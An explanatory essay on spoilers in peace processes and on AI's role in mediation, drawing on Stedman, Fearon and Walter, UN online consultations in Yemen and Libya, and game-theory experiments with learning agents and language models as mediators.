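# How an AI mediator should act toward parties that reject peaceful settlement

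## What is a spoiler, and what does AI do in peace mediation?

In peace mediation, an outsider helps the sides in an armed conflict reach an agreement. The outsider may be a diplomat, a state, an international organisation or a private foundation. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) describes a voluntary process in which the third party works with the sides' consent and helps them find terms they can all accept.

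Some parties to a conflict do not want a peaceful settlement. They refuse to talk, talk while preparing to fight, or sign an agreement and then evade it. Peace researchers have studied these parties since the 1990s and mostly call them spoilers. More recently, mediators have begun to hand parts of their work to AI systems, which raises the question of how such a system should act when one side rejects peaceful settlement.

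### Mediators and custodians

A mediator cannot impose terms. According to the United Nations, mediators usually have a lot of control over procedure, while how far they can propose the substance of a deal varies and can change over time. Mediation depends on the parties' consent, which they often give gradually. A party may at first agree to discuss only one issue, or signal its interest through a back channel. It may later withdraw its consent, or it may split, and the splinter group may try to derail the talks. Other parties never consent. They may expect to get what they want by military means, outside powers may be pushing them to fight on, or they may see mediation as an intrusion on their sovereignty. When only some of the parties agree, the mediator has to judge whether there is "sufficient consent" to begin, including whether the absent parties could wreck the process.

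After the parties sign an agreement, the mediator usually gives way to what the political scientist Stephen Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, calls custodians, the international actors that oversee its implementation. A custodian can be an organisation, a single state or a loose group of states. In the 1990s it was most often the UN. Custodians can have peacekeepers, aid money and sometimes air power, so they can protect, reward or punish. A mediator often has none of these. The United Nations advises mediators to stay clear of punitive measures that others take against a party, and notes that implementation may be best left to others. One organisation can fill both roles in the same war, but much of the research on spoilers is about what custodians did, so a mediator who reads it for advice has to check whether the same tools are available.

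### What makes a party a spoiler

In an account first published in 1997, Stedman defines a spoiler as a leader or party that sees an emerging peace as a threat to its power, world view and interests, and that uses violence to undermine it. Spoilers can therefore exist only once there is a peace process, which Stedman says begins when at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement. A government that refuses to open talks before any such commitment is not a spoiler, and neither is a movement that campaigns peacefully against a deal. "Rejecting party" is the wider term for any party that refuses a negotiated settlement, and it does not prejudge the party's reasons.

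Some of Stedman's own cases fit the violence condition only loosely. Stedman counts the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia as a spoiler in part because it signed the Paris accords, then refused to demobilise its soldiers and boycotted the elections. *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of a later journal article, defines spoilers more broadly to include groups and tactics that hinder or delay a settlement by various means. Governments and diasporas can be spoilers under this definition.

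Mishandling a spoiler can lead to mass deaths. When the Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of UN-monitored elections in 1992 and went back to war, about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists who rejected the Arusha peace accords killed more than 800,000 people in under three months. Stedman compares these cases with Mozambique, where the rebel movement RENAMO stalled and threatened but finally disarmed, to show that spoilers do not always win and that they differ in what they want.

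Stedman sorts them into three types:

- A limited spoiler has bounded aims, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power or security for its followers. It may still hold to those aims fiercely and accept heavy sacrifices for them.
- A greedy spoiler has aims that grow when the costs and risks are low and shrink when they rise.
- A total spoiler wants all the power and exclusive recognition, and its aim does not change. If it joins a peace process, it does so as a tactic.

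In principle, a custodian can use a spoiler's type to judge whether to include it in a settlement. Other parties may be able to meet a limited spoiler's demands. A greedy spoiler can join if it gets its limited demands and something stops it from adding more. On Stedman's account, a total spoiler cannot be accommodated, and the custodian has to see it defeated or marginalized until it can do little damage. These distinctions are hard to apply because a total spoiler has good reason to pose as a limited or greedy one.

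A spoiler's position inside or outside the peace process matters as well as its type. Inside spoilers sign an agreement but fail to carry out key parts of it. They work by stealth, complying enough to look sincere while keeping the capacity to attack. One of Stedman's examples is Savimbi's movement UNITA, which had signed the Bicesse accords in 1991. Outside spoilers stay out of the process, or are shut out by the other parties, and attack it openly. They assassinate moderates, time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and look for allies in the army and the police.

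Parties also differ in whether resistance to a settlement comes from the leader or from the followers. Stedman argues that a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of the government. In Rwanda, President Juvénal Habyarimana was reluctant to carry out the Arusha accords because he feared that his own followers would attack him. A concession to the leader may help a lot when the leader is the one resisting, but very little when the pressure comes from followers.

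### How custodians respond

Four strategies come up often. Inducement means meeting some of a spoiler's demands to bring it into the process or keep it there. Socialization means setting norms of conduct and tying rewards, penalties and recognition to them. In the departing-train strategy, the custodian declares the spoiler's demands illegitimate and continues the process without it, usually setting a deadline for it to join. In the withdrawal strategy, the custodian threatens to end outside support for the process unless the parties comply.

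Stedman classes the departing train and withdrawal as forms of coercion. Coercion also includes air strikes and attempts to defeat a spoiler outright, but custodians in the 1990s seldom used either. NATO's bombing of the Bosnian Serbs in 1995 is the best-known exception. A mediator can use some of these methods, such as proposing a deadline or leaving, and can also draw on incentives that other governments offer. But it usually lacks the means to protect the parties that stay in the process from the one that does not.

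### What AI does in mediation now

*When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022) argues that many mediators have an outdated picture of their work. It illustrates that picture with the Iranian nuclear deal, parts of which negotiators reportedly worked out in a room in Geneva with all non-essential electronics removed to prevent leaks. Mediators have long been information brokers, who build trust and reduce uncertainty by telling each side things it did not know. But the parties now fight part of the war on social media, and public consultations produce more text than a small team can read. Mediators turn to machines mainly because those who cannot keep up lose their position as brokers.

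Much of this work is routine, and *“Digital peacemaking” terminology* (2026), by the Finnish peace foundation CMI, describes some of it. In Yemen, people sent CMI voice notes in Yemeni Arabic over WhatsApp, and OpenAI's software transcribed and translated them. In the South Caucasus, a tool called Talk to the City grouped written answers by theme and highlighted the ideas with the most support. A "mediator assistant" can summarise each side's statements, keep track of the actors, suggest more neutral wording and propose options from past cases. Such analysis can also cover spoilers, and the Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* (2025) recommends that conflict analysis identify potential spoilers and how they use social media.

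The language of a question can change the answer, though. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Martin Wählisch and Felix Kufus, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, gave casualty figures for Israeli airstrikes that were on average 34% lower when researchers asked in Hebrew than in Arabic. That model is long out of date, but two delegations that consult the same system in their own languages could still get different facts.

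#### The UN consultations in Yemen and Libya

The best-documented uses are large online consultations. On 8 and 9 June 2020 the UN envoy's office for Yemen (OSESGY) used a commercial platform, Remesh, to question more than 500 Yemenis over three hours of live discussion. According to OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, this was the first time an active UN mediation had used the technology, which lets one person hold a conversation with up to 1,000 others at once. The moderator posts a question, participants type anonymous answers and then see each other's, and the software analyses the responses as they come in.

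OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020) reports that 95% of participants said an effective response to the coronavirus required a nationwide ceasefire, 85% called a resumption of peace talks both important and urgent, and 99% said the same of paying civil servants' salaries. But the UN had found the participants through Yemeni and international NGOs, and most participants worked in civil society. About 57% lived inside Yemen, and roughly a third were women. The envoy, Martin Griffiths, acknowledged that such exercises are limited in reach and representation. A mediator can learn a good deal from figures like these about what organised civilians want, but almost nothing about whether an armed movement will stop fighting.

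Two participants whom OSESGY interviewed afterwards liked the anonymity but also had complaints. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to keep refreshing the page on a slow connection. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid organisation, did not have enough time to answer the open-ended questions. Luqman objected more to the peace process itself, which was designed as a deal between two parties. Luqman named exclusion as the main threat to peace in Yemen and wanted the UN to listen to more people, "even if they are armed".

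The UN mission in Libya, UNSMIL, ran similar dialogues. In October 2020 it heard from about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, the vast majority of whom saw no military solution. When it asked what would happen if all current efforts failed, the most common answer was "war". It held a second dialogue with 1,000 Libyans in January 2021, just after a committee of the UN-led political talks had met in Geneva. UNSMIL reported in *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) that over 70% viewed the meeting's results as positive, but that participants feared obstruction from what they called the "status quo" party. A mediator can learn from this whom the public expects to block a deal, but it is only an accusation, and the people making it may have their own reasons.

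Wählisch and Kufus also suggest that AI could widen participation to potential spoilers who would otherwise have no voice in the process. The Yemen and Libya exercises did not test this, because they gathered views from the public. A commander with something to hide has little reason to disclose it in an online chat run by the UN.

#### Scenarios, drafts and monitoring

Other uses are at an earlier stage. Dialogue Action's *New Directions in Mediation & Conflict Resolution* (2025), which grew out of roundtables with mediators, officials and technology companies, proposes AI scenario-planning tools that parties would use to explore how an agreement might unfold and where its implementation could stall. The paper also warns that parties to an armed conflict rarely make a simple calculation of costs and benefits, so an optimal answer from a machine may not move them. If that is right, a tool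 that generates attractive options should help most with a party that is at least open to trading concessions.

*AI and the Future of Conflict* describes systems that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is exploring to help with drafting. They organise large sets of documents and track proposals from one draft to the next.

Monitoring matters particularly for inside spoilers, who depend on their actions going unnoticed. At a webinar in May 2026, the legal scholar Rafael Dean Brown, drawing on experience with the Colombia mediation in Doha, listed possible tools for detecting ceasefire violations: camera networks, satellite alerts, drones, and software that combines their data to find emerging hotspots. The Centre for International Law's *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026), the webinar's report, also records Brown's warning that such tools can damage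 trust and privacy if nobody has set clear legal limits or consulted the communities concerned. Both sides may accept a system that monitors both armies, but a system that seems to monitor only one gives that side a grievance.

#### AI as the mediator

So far, AI has mediated directly mostly in experiments, and the disputes have been mild. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared a system built on large language models, the AI models that generate text, with a human mediator in preparing people to discuss a conflict between roommates. The designers chose this preparatory phase to complement the human mediator rather than replace one. Such a conflict probably doesn't involve a party that signs an agreement as cover for a military offensive, as a spoiler might. In another experiment, which Wählisch and Kufus discuss, people found AI-written statements clearer, more informative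 and more impartial than those of human mediators. Researchers have also begun to test when and how models intervene in cross-cultural disputes, as in *CC-Mediation* (2026).

### What mediators want from AI, and what worries them

CSIS and the Doha Forum, an international policy conference in Qatar, held a workshop on these questions with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Yasir Atalan, Benjamin Jensen and Ian Reynolds report in *AI and the Future of Mediation* that mediators were under the most pressure from the number and complexity of the actors in today's conflicts and from fragmented information. Mediation teams are often small and short of time, and they lack secure analytical support. They still have to anticipate spoilers, which is one of their core tasks.

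The uses that Atalan and colleagues identify follow from this. AI could pull together scattered information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor an agreement after it is signed. The central concerns were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. A mediator hears things in private that could get people killed if leaked, and a leak could also end the mediation. A summary that misstates a party's position, even slightly, can look like bias or bad faith. The three researchers also warn that a tool could undermine the mediator's neutrality or control of the process. They want political judgement to stay in human hands, as does CMI in its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*.

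Using AI to analyze parties that reject settlement raises a particular confidentiality problem. To tell whether a movement is stalling or sincere, an analyst would want the private conversations, the intelligence reports and the record of broken promises, but a careful mediator would hesitate to give these to an outside company's system.

### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can take part in a peace process in three ways, and its duties toward a rejecting party are different in each.

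In most of the uses described above, AI advises the mediator. It analyses, translates, drafts or plans, and a human then decides what to do. If the AI wrongly labels a party a spoiler, the mediator has a chance to catch the mistake before it affects the party. Monitoring tools work in much the same way, although a custodian's staff may read their output instead of the mediator.

When an AI system advises one party, it helps that side get more of what it wants. This already happens at a high level. 24 Канал reported in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) that Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, said in November 2026 that he was using AI to analyse draft peace terms with Ukraine and make them better reflect Russia's position. Neither the other side nor the mediator has to agree to such use, and they may never learn of it. Such an adviser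 could help a wary party find terms it can accept, but it could equally help a party that has no intention of settling to produce plausible objections for months.

When AI acts as the mediator, it communicates with the parties itself and proposes steps or terms. Like a human mediator, it needs the parties' consent and has to treat them fairly, but it can't force anyone to accept a proposal or protect anyone from a party that refuses.

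## Why do some parties reject any settlement, and can incentives change that?

A mediator cannot force a deal, so it has to find terms that each side prefers to continuing the war. Sometimes such terms exist but the parties overlook or distrust them, and sometimes there are none. The two situations look much the same to the mediator because the party keeps refusing in both, but a better offer may work only in the first.

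### The bargaining range

Political scientists often study this question with a simple model. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when both would do better to agree at the start on whatever terms they would end up with after fighting, and so avoid the destruction.

Two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses a and B loses b from the fighting itself. On average A gets p − a from war, so it prefers any share larger than that. B gets 1 − p − b on average, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + b. Any share for A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, is the total loss the two sides avoid by not fighting.

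Say A has a 60% chance of winning a war (p = 0.6) and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Both are better off with any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

The damage from fighting is measured relative to what is at stake. If both sides care so much about the territory that the same damage counts as only 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62, which leaves a mediator little room for error. Such narrow ranges may be common in civil wars. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) describes an argument that the winner of a civil war gets the whole state and permanently removes a rival, so each side will accept far more damage to win.

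Fearon's result depends on a few assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not like gambling, and would take half the territory for certain over a coin toss for all of it. The territory must be divisible. Each side must lose something by fighting, which would not be true of a side that enjoyed war for its own sake. Fearon also leaves out leaders who act irrationally and leaders who collect the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the harm, although Fearon thinks this second group matters a great deal in practice. A party that turns down every settlement may well break one of these assumptions.

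### When there is no deal to find

Suppose A profits from the war. Its commander sells diamonds from the land it holds, taxes the roads, and has a rank that would mean nothing in peacetime. A now gains a net 0.25 from fighting instead of losing 0.1, so it expects 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 from war. B still won't concede more than 0.7, so no settlement is acceptable to both, however skilfully it is drafted.

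Incentives might reopen the range of possible deals. If sanctions on the diamonds and the offer of a good job after the war cut A's gain from fighting to 0.05, A needs only 0.65, and the range runs from 0.65 to 0.7. Under these assumptions, a deal exists whenever A's gain from fighting is smaller than B's cost. This is one reason to look at where a movement's money comes from. RENAMO in Mozambique, for example, had little war revenue to give up.

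Making A less likely to win doesn't have the same effect. Suppose outsiders arm B until A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and A still gains 0.25 from fighting. A now needs only 0.65, but B will concede at most 0.5. The gap is still 0.15, so a deal is no closer, though B would get better terms if one ever became possible. In practice, arming B might also raise A's losses or cut into its income, and that could make a deal possible.

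Now suppose that A wants total power and places no value on anything less. War is still worth 0.5 to it, because it has a 60% chance of getting what it wants. A 90% share is worth zero to A, just as a 70% share is, so raising the offer makes no difference. B will not hand over everything, since it expects 0.3 from fighting, so no split works. This is roughly what Stedman means by a total spoiler. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been so willing to gamble, though Hitler may have been an exception.

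For a party like this, the chance of winning does matter. If A's chance falls below its cost of 0.1, fighting is worth less than nothing, and A does better by stopping even though peace gives it nothing it wants. On these numbers, Stedman's advice that custodians should see a total spoiler defeated or marginalised makes sense. Krasner and Eikenberry (2018) take a similar view of "irreconcilables", whom they distinguish from spoilers, in *Conclusion*, the closing essay of a journal series on civil wars. They write that ending a war with irreconcilables often takes military victory or partition, but a mediator can't bring about either.

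#### Issues that resist division

Fearon doubts that many wars happen because the disputed issue allows no compromise. Some issues do seem that way. In 1870, for example, France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. But parties can usually add money, bring in other issues or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. When they don't, the obstacle is more likely to be domestic politics than the issue itself.

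Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided. For example, if a lottery gives A total power with probability 0.6, A gets 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 from war, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. Both gain, even if A cares only about total power. But whoever loses the lottery still has an army. Savimbi went back to war after losing an election for a powerful presidency, which is about as close to such a lottery as politics gets.

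### Refusing a deal that both sides would prefer

Most of Fearon's article is about wars that happen even though a deal was possible. One cause is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to lie about them.

With the original costs of 0.1 each, suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.9 and B thinks A's chance is 0.6. A demands at least 0.8 and B offers at most 0.7, so no settlement satisfies both. The range disappears once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 0.2, the total they would save by not fighting. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, partly because Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. Japan made repeated offers, but Russia turned down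 any real compromise because it thought Japan would not dare attack.

A party can also reject a settlement as a calculated risk. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise the two sides fight and A gets 0.5. If A thinks B's cost is more likely to be 0.3 than 0.1, it gets more on average by demanding 0.9. A mediator would then see A turn down an offer of 0.7, even though A prefers that offer to war.

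A learns nothing when B says what it would fight over, because B would make the same threat whether or not it meant it. In July 1914, for example, Russian officials told the Germans that Russia would not accept an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect in Berlin.

A neutral third party can ease part of this problem. A general may show a mediator evidence that would be dangerous in enemy hands, so long as it stays confidential. But the general still gains from exaggerating if the mediator passes the claim on or drafts terms around it. An AI adviser faces the same problem. It may read every speech and every private message to the mediation team, but reading more of them won't help very much if a bluffing party could just as easily say the same things.

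### Deals that nobody can trust

The other cause is that a party may like the terms but doubt that the other side will keep to them. Walter argues that this commitment problem is the main obstacle to settling civil wars.

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20% of civil wars did. Yet by Walter's count, 17 of 41 civil wars had formal peace negotiations, and in 94% of those the parties drafted at least a ceasefire. They usually then went back to fighting. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, reports that only a third of all negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties carried out.

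Walter's explanation is that settling a civil war requires the sides to disarm. After a war between states, each army goes home and stays armed, so if one side cheats, the other is in roughly the same position as before. The sides in a civil war have to live in one country and must eventually give up their separate armies. While they disarm, neither can punish the other for cheating, and either might not survive an attack. Disarming in small, matching steps doesn't solve this, because at some point a side can no longer defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then to attack.

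In the example above, A expects 0.5 from war, and the two sides have agreed to give it 0.6. To get that, A must disarm, and if B then attacks, A is left with 0.2. A will refuse if it thinks the chance of betrayal is more than 25%. Raising the offer to 0.7, the most B would ever concede, increases the risk A will bear only to 40%. If B would also kill A's leaders and their families, a far smaller risk is enough to make A refuse. Walter suggests that a disarmament plan that is 95% safe on paper can still look too dangerous to the people who have to follow it.

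An inducement is a poor tool here because the party needs someone to protect it, not a better offer. Sudan's Anya Nya rebels delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety. UNITA likewise refused to start demobilising until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place. Walter finds that civil war negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement, and usually failed when none did. But outside powers may choose to get involved in wars that are close to ending anyway, which could explain part of this result.

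Walter writes that a guarantee is believable only if the guarantor has its own interest in the country, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a way to show that it intends to stay, such as stationing soldiers where troops assemble. A mediator has none of these, but it can look for a state that does and help the parties state what they need protection from.

Walter notes in a footnote that guarantees can't end a war that the fighters don't want to end. If A gains 0.25 from fighting, even a perfect guarantee leaves it with at most 0.7 in peace, compared with 0.85 in war.

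Power can also shift after the parties sign. Suppose A has accepted 0.6, and the government then disbands its army faster than A does. A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, war is now worth 0.7 to A, and A walks out even though its aims haven't changed. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts of this kind cause bargaining to break down. They are especially hard to manage when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, because whoever gives up the high ground will be weaker in the next round of talks.

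### Is the cause the leader, the balance of power or the peace process?

Researchers disagree about which of these explanations fits the parties that have wrecked peace agreements, and each view leads to different advice for mediators.

Stedman emphasizes parties' aims and leaders. Two movements with similar armies can behave differently because one leader wants a share of power and the other wants all of it. On this view, a mediator should find out what the leader wants before deciding whether another offer is worth making.

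Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major disagree in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006/07), arguing that a spoiler's behavior depends mostly on its relative power and opportunities. A movement that could win by going back to war acts like a total spoiler, but the same movement settles for less and looks like a limited spoiler when it is too weak to win. The example of the government that disarms too fast fits their view well. On this view, a mediator should spend less time on what a leader really wants and more on whether anyone could gain by leaving the process. In practice, the mediator would try to keep forces in balance while the parties disarm, cut off sources of money and arms, and avoid scheduling disarmament before the peacekeepers arrive.

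Edward Newman and Oliver Richmond argue that an imposed peace process can create spoilers. Outsiders often design the process around their own idea of a good settlement and choose whom to invite, and a group may resist because the process threatens it or leaves it out. The label "spoiler" is also political, because it tends to come from those who benefit from the process and makes an objection to the terms look like an attack on peace. Newman and Richmond would have the mediator ask who wrote the agenda and who is missing, and be ready to change the process before treating a refusal as sabotage.

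Angola shows how hard it is to choose between the two explanations. Savimbi's return to war in 1992 fits Stedman's account of a leader who wanted total power. It also fits Greenhill and Major's account, because UNITA still had an army and access to diamonds, and the UN force was small. UNITA later fought on for years while its military position got worse, which is easier to explain by Savimbi's aims. Government soldiers killed Savimbi in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire about six weeks later. But UNITA had also lost most of its strength by then, so the end of the war fits both accounts.

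Greenhill and Major's view is probably the best place for a mediator to start. Troops, weapons and money are easier to observe than intentions, and keeping them in balance is useful whatever the leader wants. An AI adviser can also support this work with existing monitoring tools. Newman and Richmond's questions are easy to ask and can prevent the serious mistake of leaving a party with a reasonable complaint outside the process, where extremists sometimes turn to violence. Stedman's types matter most when a party still refuses after the balance of power has shifted against it and its complaints have had a fair hearing.

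### Mediators in game theory

Computer scientists use "mediator" in a different sense, and their theory of mediators is the part of this subject that researchers have tested most directly with AI. In *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz describe a trusted third party that players in a game can allow to move for them. The mediator acts for everyone who delegates to it and has no control over anyone else. In the example that follows, the players know its plan in advance.

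The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Now add a mediator with a simple plan. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. In this table, A's payoff comes first:

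| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. A player who refuses can no longer exploit the one who agreed, and gets 1 instead of 3. The mediator has removed the fear of being the only one to cooperate, which is also what Walter's guarantors do. It has done so without changing anyone's aims or paying anyone.

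But suppose A values mutual fighting at 4 instead of 1. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too. If A refuses, the mediator defects for B, the two sides fight, and A gets 4. So A refuses, and no plan that leads to mutual cooperation will change its mind, which is another form of the empty bargaining range.

Payments could still help. B gets 1 from fighting and 3 from peace, so it could give A up to 2 and be no worse off. If B pays A 1.5, A gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5, and both do better than they would by fighting. They would need a contract that also penalises either side for cheating. If A valued fighting at 6, B would have to pay more than 3, but B gains only 2 from peace.

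#### Experiments with learning agents

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple software agents and a mediator together by trial and error. In a prisoner's dilemma without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, they delegated their choice to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate when both agents delegated, and to defect on an agent's behalf when only that agent delegated.

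With three agents, a new problem appeared. Each could contribute to a common pot, which the game doubled and split equally among all three. The mediator contributed for its members whenever at least two had joined, so the third agent did best by staying out and taking its share without contributing. Ivanov and colleagues then trained the mediator to stop outsiders from gaining this way. In theory, when only two agents have joined, the mediator should contribute for them just 75% of the time, which leaves the third no better off outside than inside. The trained mediator came close to that rate. Average rewards rose from 0.65 to 0.89, where 1 is full cooperation, and with ten agents they rose from almost nothing to 0.83.

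Peace processes also have holdouts of this kind, such as an armed group that benefits from a ceasefire it never signed. The remedy would be hard to apply here, because the ceasefire would have to lapse a quarter of the time to put pressure on the holdouts, and the people living under it would suffer.

In another game, one agent could sacrifice its own payoff to produce a larger total for the pair. A mediator that aimed only for the highest total chose the sacrifice, and that agent almost never delegated to it. When Ivanov and colleagues added a rule that joining must leave each agent at least as well off as staying out, the agent delegated 98% of the time. So the refusal came from a badly designed mediator, much as Newman and Richmond would expect. An AI mediator that seeks the greatest total benefit could make the same mistake with a minority whose losses look small compared with the total.

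*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a mediator designed to leave no delegating agent worse off. When the mediator was wrong about what the agents wanted, results fell back to about what they would have been without it, since agents were free to ignore it. Mistakes in a peace process can do much more harm. A party that has already disarmed because a mediator misjudged its enemy can't go back to where it started.

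Ivanov and colleagues also tested a two-round game in which cooperating would lower one agent's payoff in the first round and raise it by more in the second. That agent delegated in the first round only about 1% of the time when it could decide each round separately, but 99% of the time when a single decision covered both rounds. Peace negotiators bundle issues for much the same reason, though a real party can collect its gains and leave halfway through.

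#### Language models as the players

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first test with language models. It had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models ranged from the older GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the leading AI companies have since released stronger systems. Each model proposed a plan for a mediator, the models voted on the plans, and they then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

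On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models scored 0.07 without help, 0.70 with a mediator, and 0.80 with contracts that let players promise each other payments. Playing the same opponent repeatedly gave 0.59. Letting models see how a new partner had treated others gave only 0.23 to 0.32, depending on how much history they saw. When the researchers simulated a population in which the better-scoring models spread and the others died out, mediation led to full cooperation.

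Some of the refusals were errors. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator and often failed to delegate when delegating was the best move. Sometimes it worked out the right choice but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". People also turn down good offers by mistake or out of habit, which is another reason not to treat a refusal as proof of a party's aims.

These results provide little evidence about a party that wants war, because in all four games every player did better if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a mediator can get rational players to an outcome that all of them prefer to the one they would reach without it, but the proof doesn't cover a player who prefers to fight. Even where everyone would gain from cooperating, the outcome in which everyone refuses to delegate to the mediator is still stable, because no player can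 do better by delegating alone.

### How delegation differs from peace mediation

In the games, an agent that delegates gives up control of its move, so it can't claim to have joined and then defect. No armed movement will hand its army to a mediator, human or AI, so an inside spoiler can still defect after joining, for example by sending some of its soldiers to the camps and hiding the rest.

The mediator in the game also takes part in the conflict, and its plan works because whenever one side refuses, it defects on behalf of the side that agreed. In a war, this would mean returning fire for that side, while the United Nations advises mediators to avoid even milder punishments. A state with troops on the ground, acting as custodian or guarantor, is closer to the game's mediator.

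The theory also assumes that the players know the payoffs and that each player is a single agent with fixed aims. A mediator spends much of its time trying to find out what the parties' payoffs and aims are, and a party may not act as a single agent. A rebel movement, for example, may have a political wing that wants to settle and field commanders who make their living from the war, and a mediator may not know which of them will prevail.

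Ivanov and colleagues mention a weaker kind of mediator that only recommends moves, and an AI mediator in peace talks would be much closer to that. In a prisoner's dilemma, its recommendations can't produce cooperation, because each side still does better by defecting. They can work when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, because both then need only a believable signal to start. Otherwise, a state or organisation with soldiers or money has to change what the parties stand to gain. The mediator can help find one and work out what it would need to promise.

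## How can a mediator tell hard bargaining from a commitment to war?

A party that is bluffing, one that is afraid to disarm and one that prefers war can all give a mediator the same refusal. The mediator has to work out which kind of party it faces, often in a hurry and mostly from evidence the party controls.

### What the mediator has to find out

Stedman lists six uncertainties that call for skilled diagnosis. The list is for custodians, but a mediator facing a rejecting party has much the same questions:

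- what the party's goals are, from redress of a grievance to total power
- what it intended by a broken promise or an attack
- how committed it is, meaning how much loss and risk it will accept
- how far the leader controls the followers
- how united the party is
- how a response would affect the party, the other parties and interested outside states

A mediator can know what a group did and still find it hard to tell why. A group outside the talks may bomb a city to force its way into them, or to frighten the other parties out of settling. The mediator can also easily misjudge the effects of its response. Leniency toward one party can encourage the others to cheat, while pressure on that party can lead its enemy to think it has gained an ally and can now attack.

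The UN mission in Cambodia was seriously divided over how much control the government leader, Hun Sen, had over hard-liners. The head of the mission, Yasushi Akashi, feared that Hun Sen's hold was weak and that the hard-liners would go back to war if the UN pushed too hard. Akashi's staff thought Hun Sen was firmly in control. Akashi held back, and when Hun Sen's party lost the election of May 1993, it used riots and a threat of secession to get more power than its votes had earned. But a leader who claims that extremists limit what he can do may be telling the truth. Analysts never agreed on whether Habyarimana was stalling in Rwanda to help the extremists or because he feared them.

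### Fear, greed and deceit

A movement that signs an agreement but keeps half its soldiers away from the disarmament camps may have any of three motives. It may want the deal but be afraid to put its safety in its enemy's hands. It may want the deal to survive but with a bigger share for itself, and think that a hidden force will help it in an election or in later bargaining. Or it may have signed because peace looked like the easiest way to take power, and be keeping an army in case that fails.

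In all three cases the mediator sees half-empty camps. In principle, the mediator should be able to tell the motives apart by how each party responds when circumstances change. A frightened party should send more soldiers once peacekeepers arrive, and a greedy one should do so when holding them back starts to hurt its interests. But RENAMO kept stalling after its peacekeepers arrived, even though its aims turned out to be limited.

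Inside spoilers make it harder to tell hard bargaining from a commitment to war. They want the peace process to continue for as long as it strengthens them, and their partial compliance looks much like that of a sincere but nervous party.

In the months after it signed the Paris accords in 1991, the Khmer Rouge sat on Cambodia's transitional council and cooperated on humanitarian projects, but it also broke the ceasefire and restricted the UN's movements. It had a real grievance, since rioters incited by the government had attacked its representative in the capital. Some experts concluded that the movement was split between moderates who wanted peace and hard-liners who wanted war. But interviews with its officials and soldiers suggest that the movement supported the peace process only insofar as the process promised a return to power.

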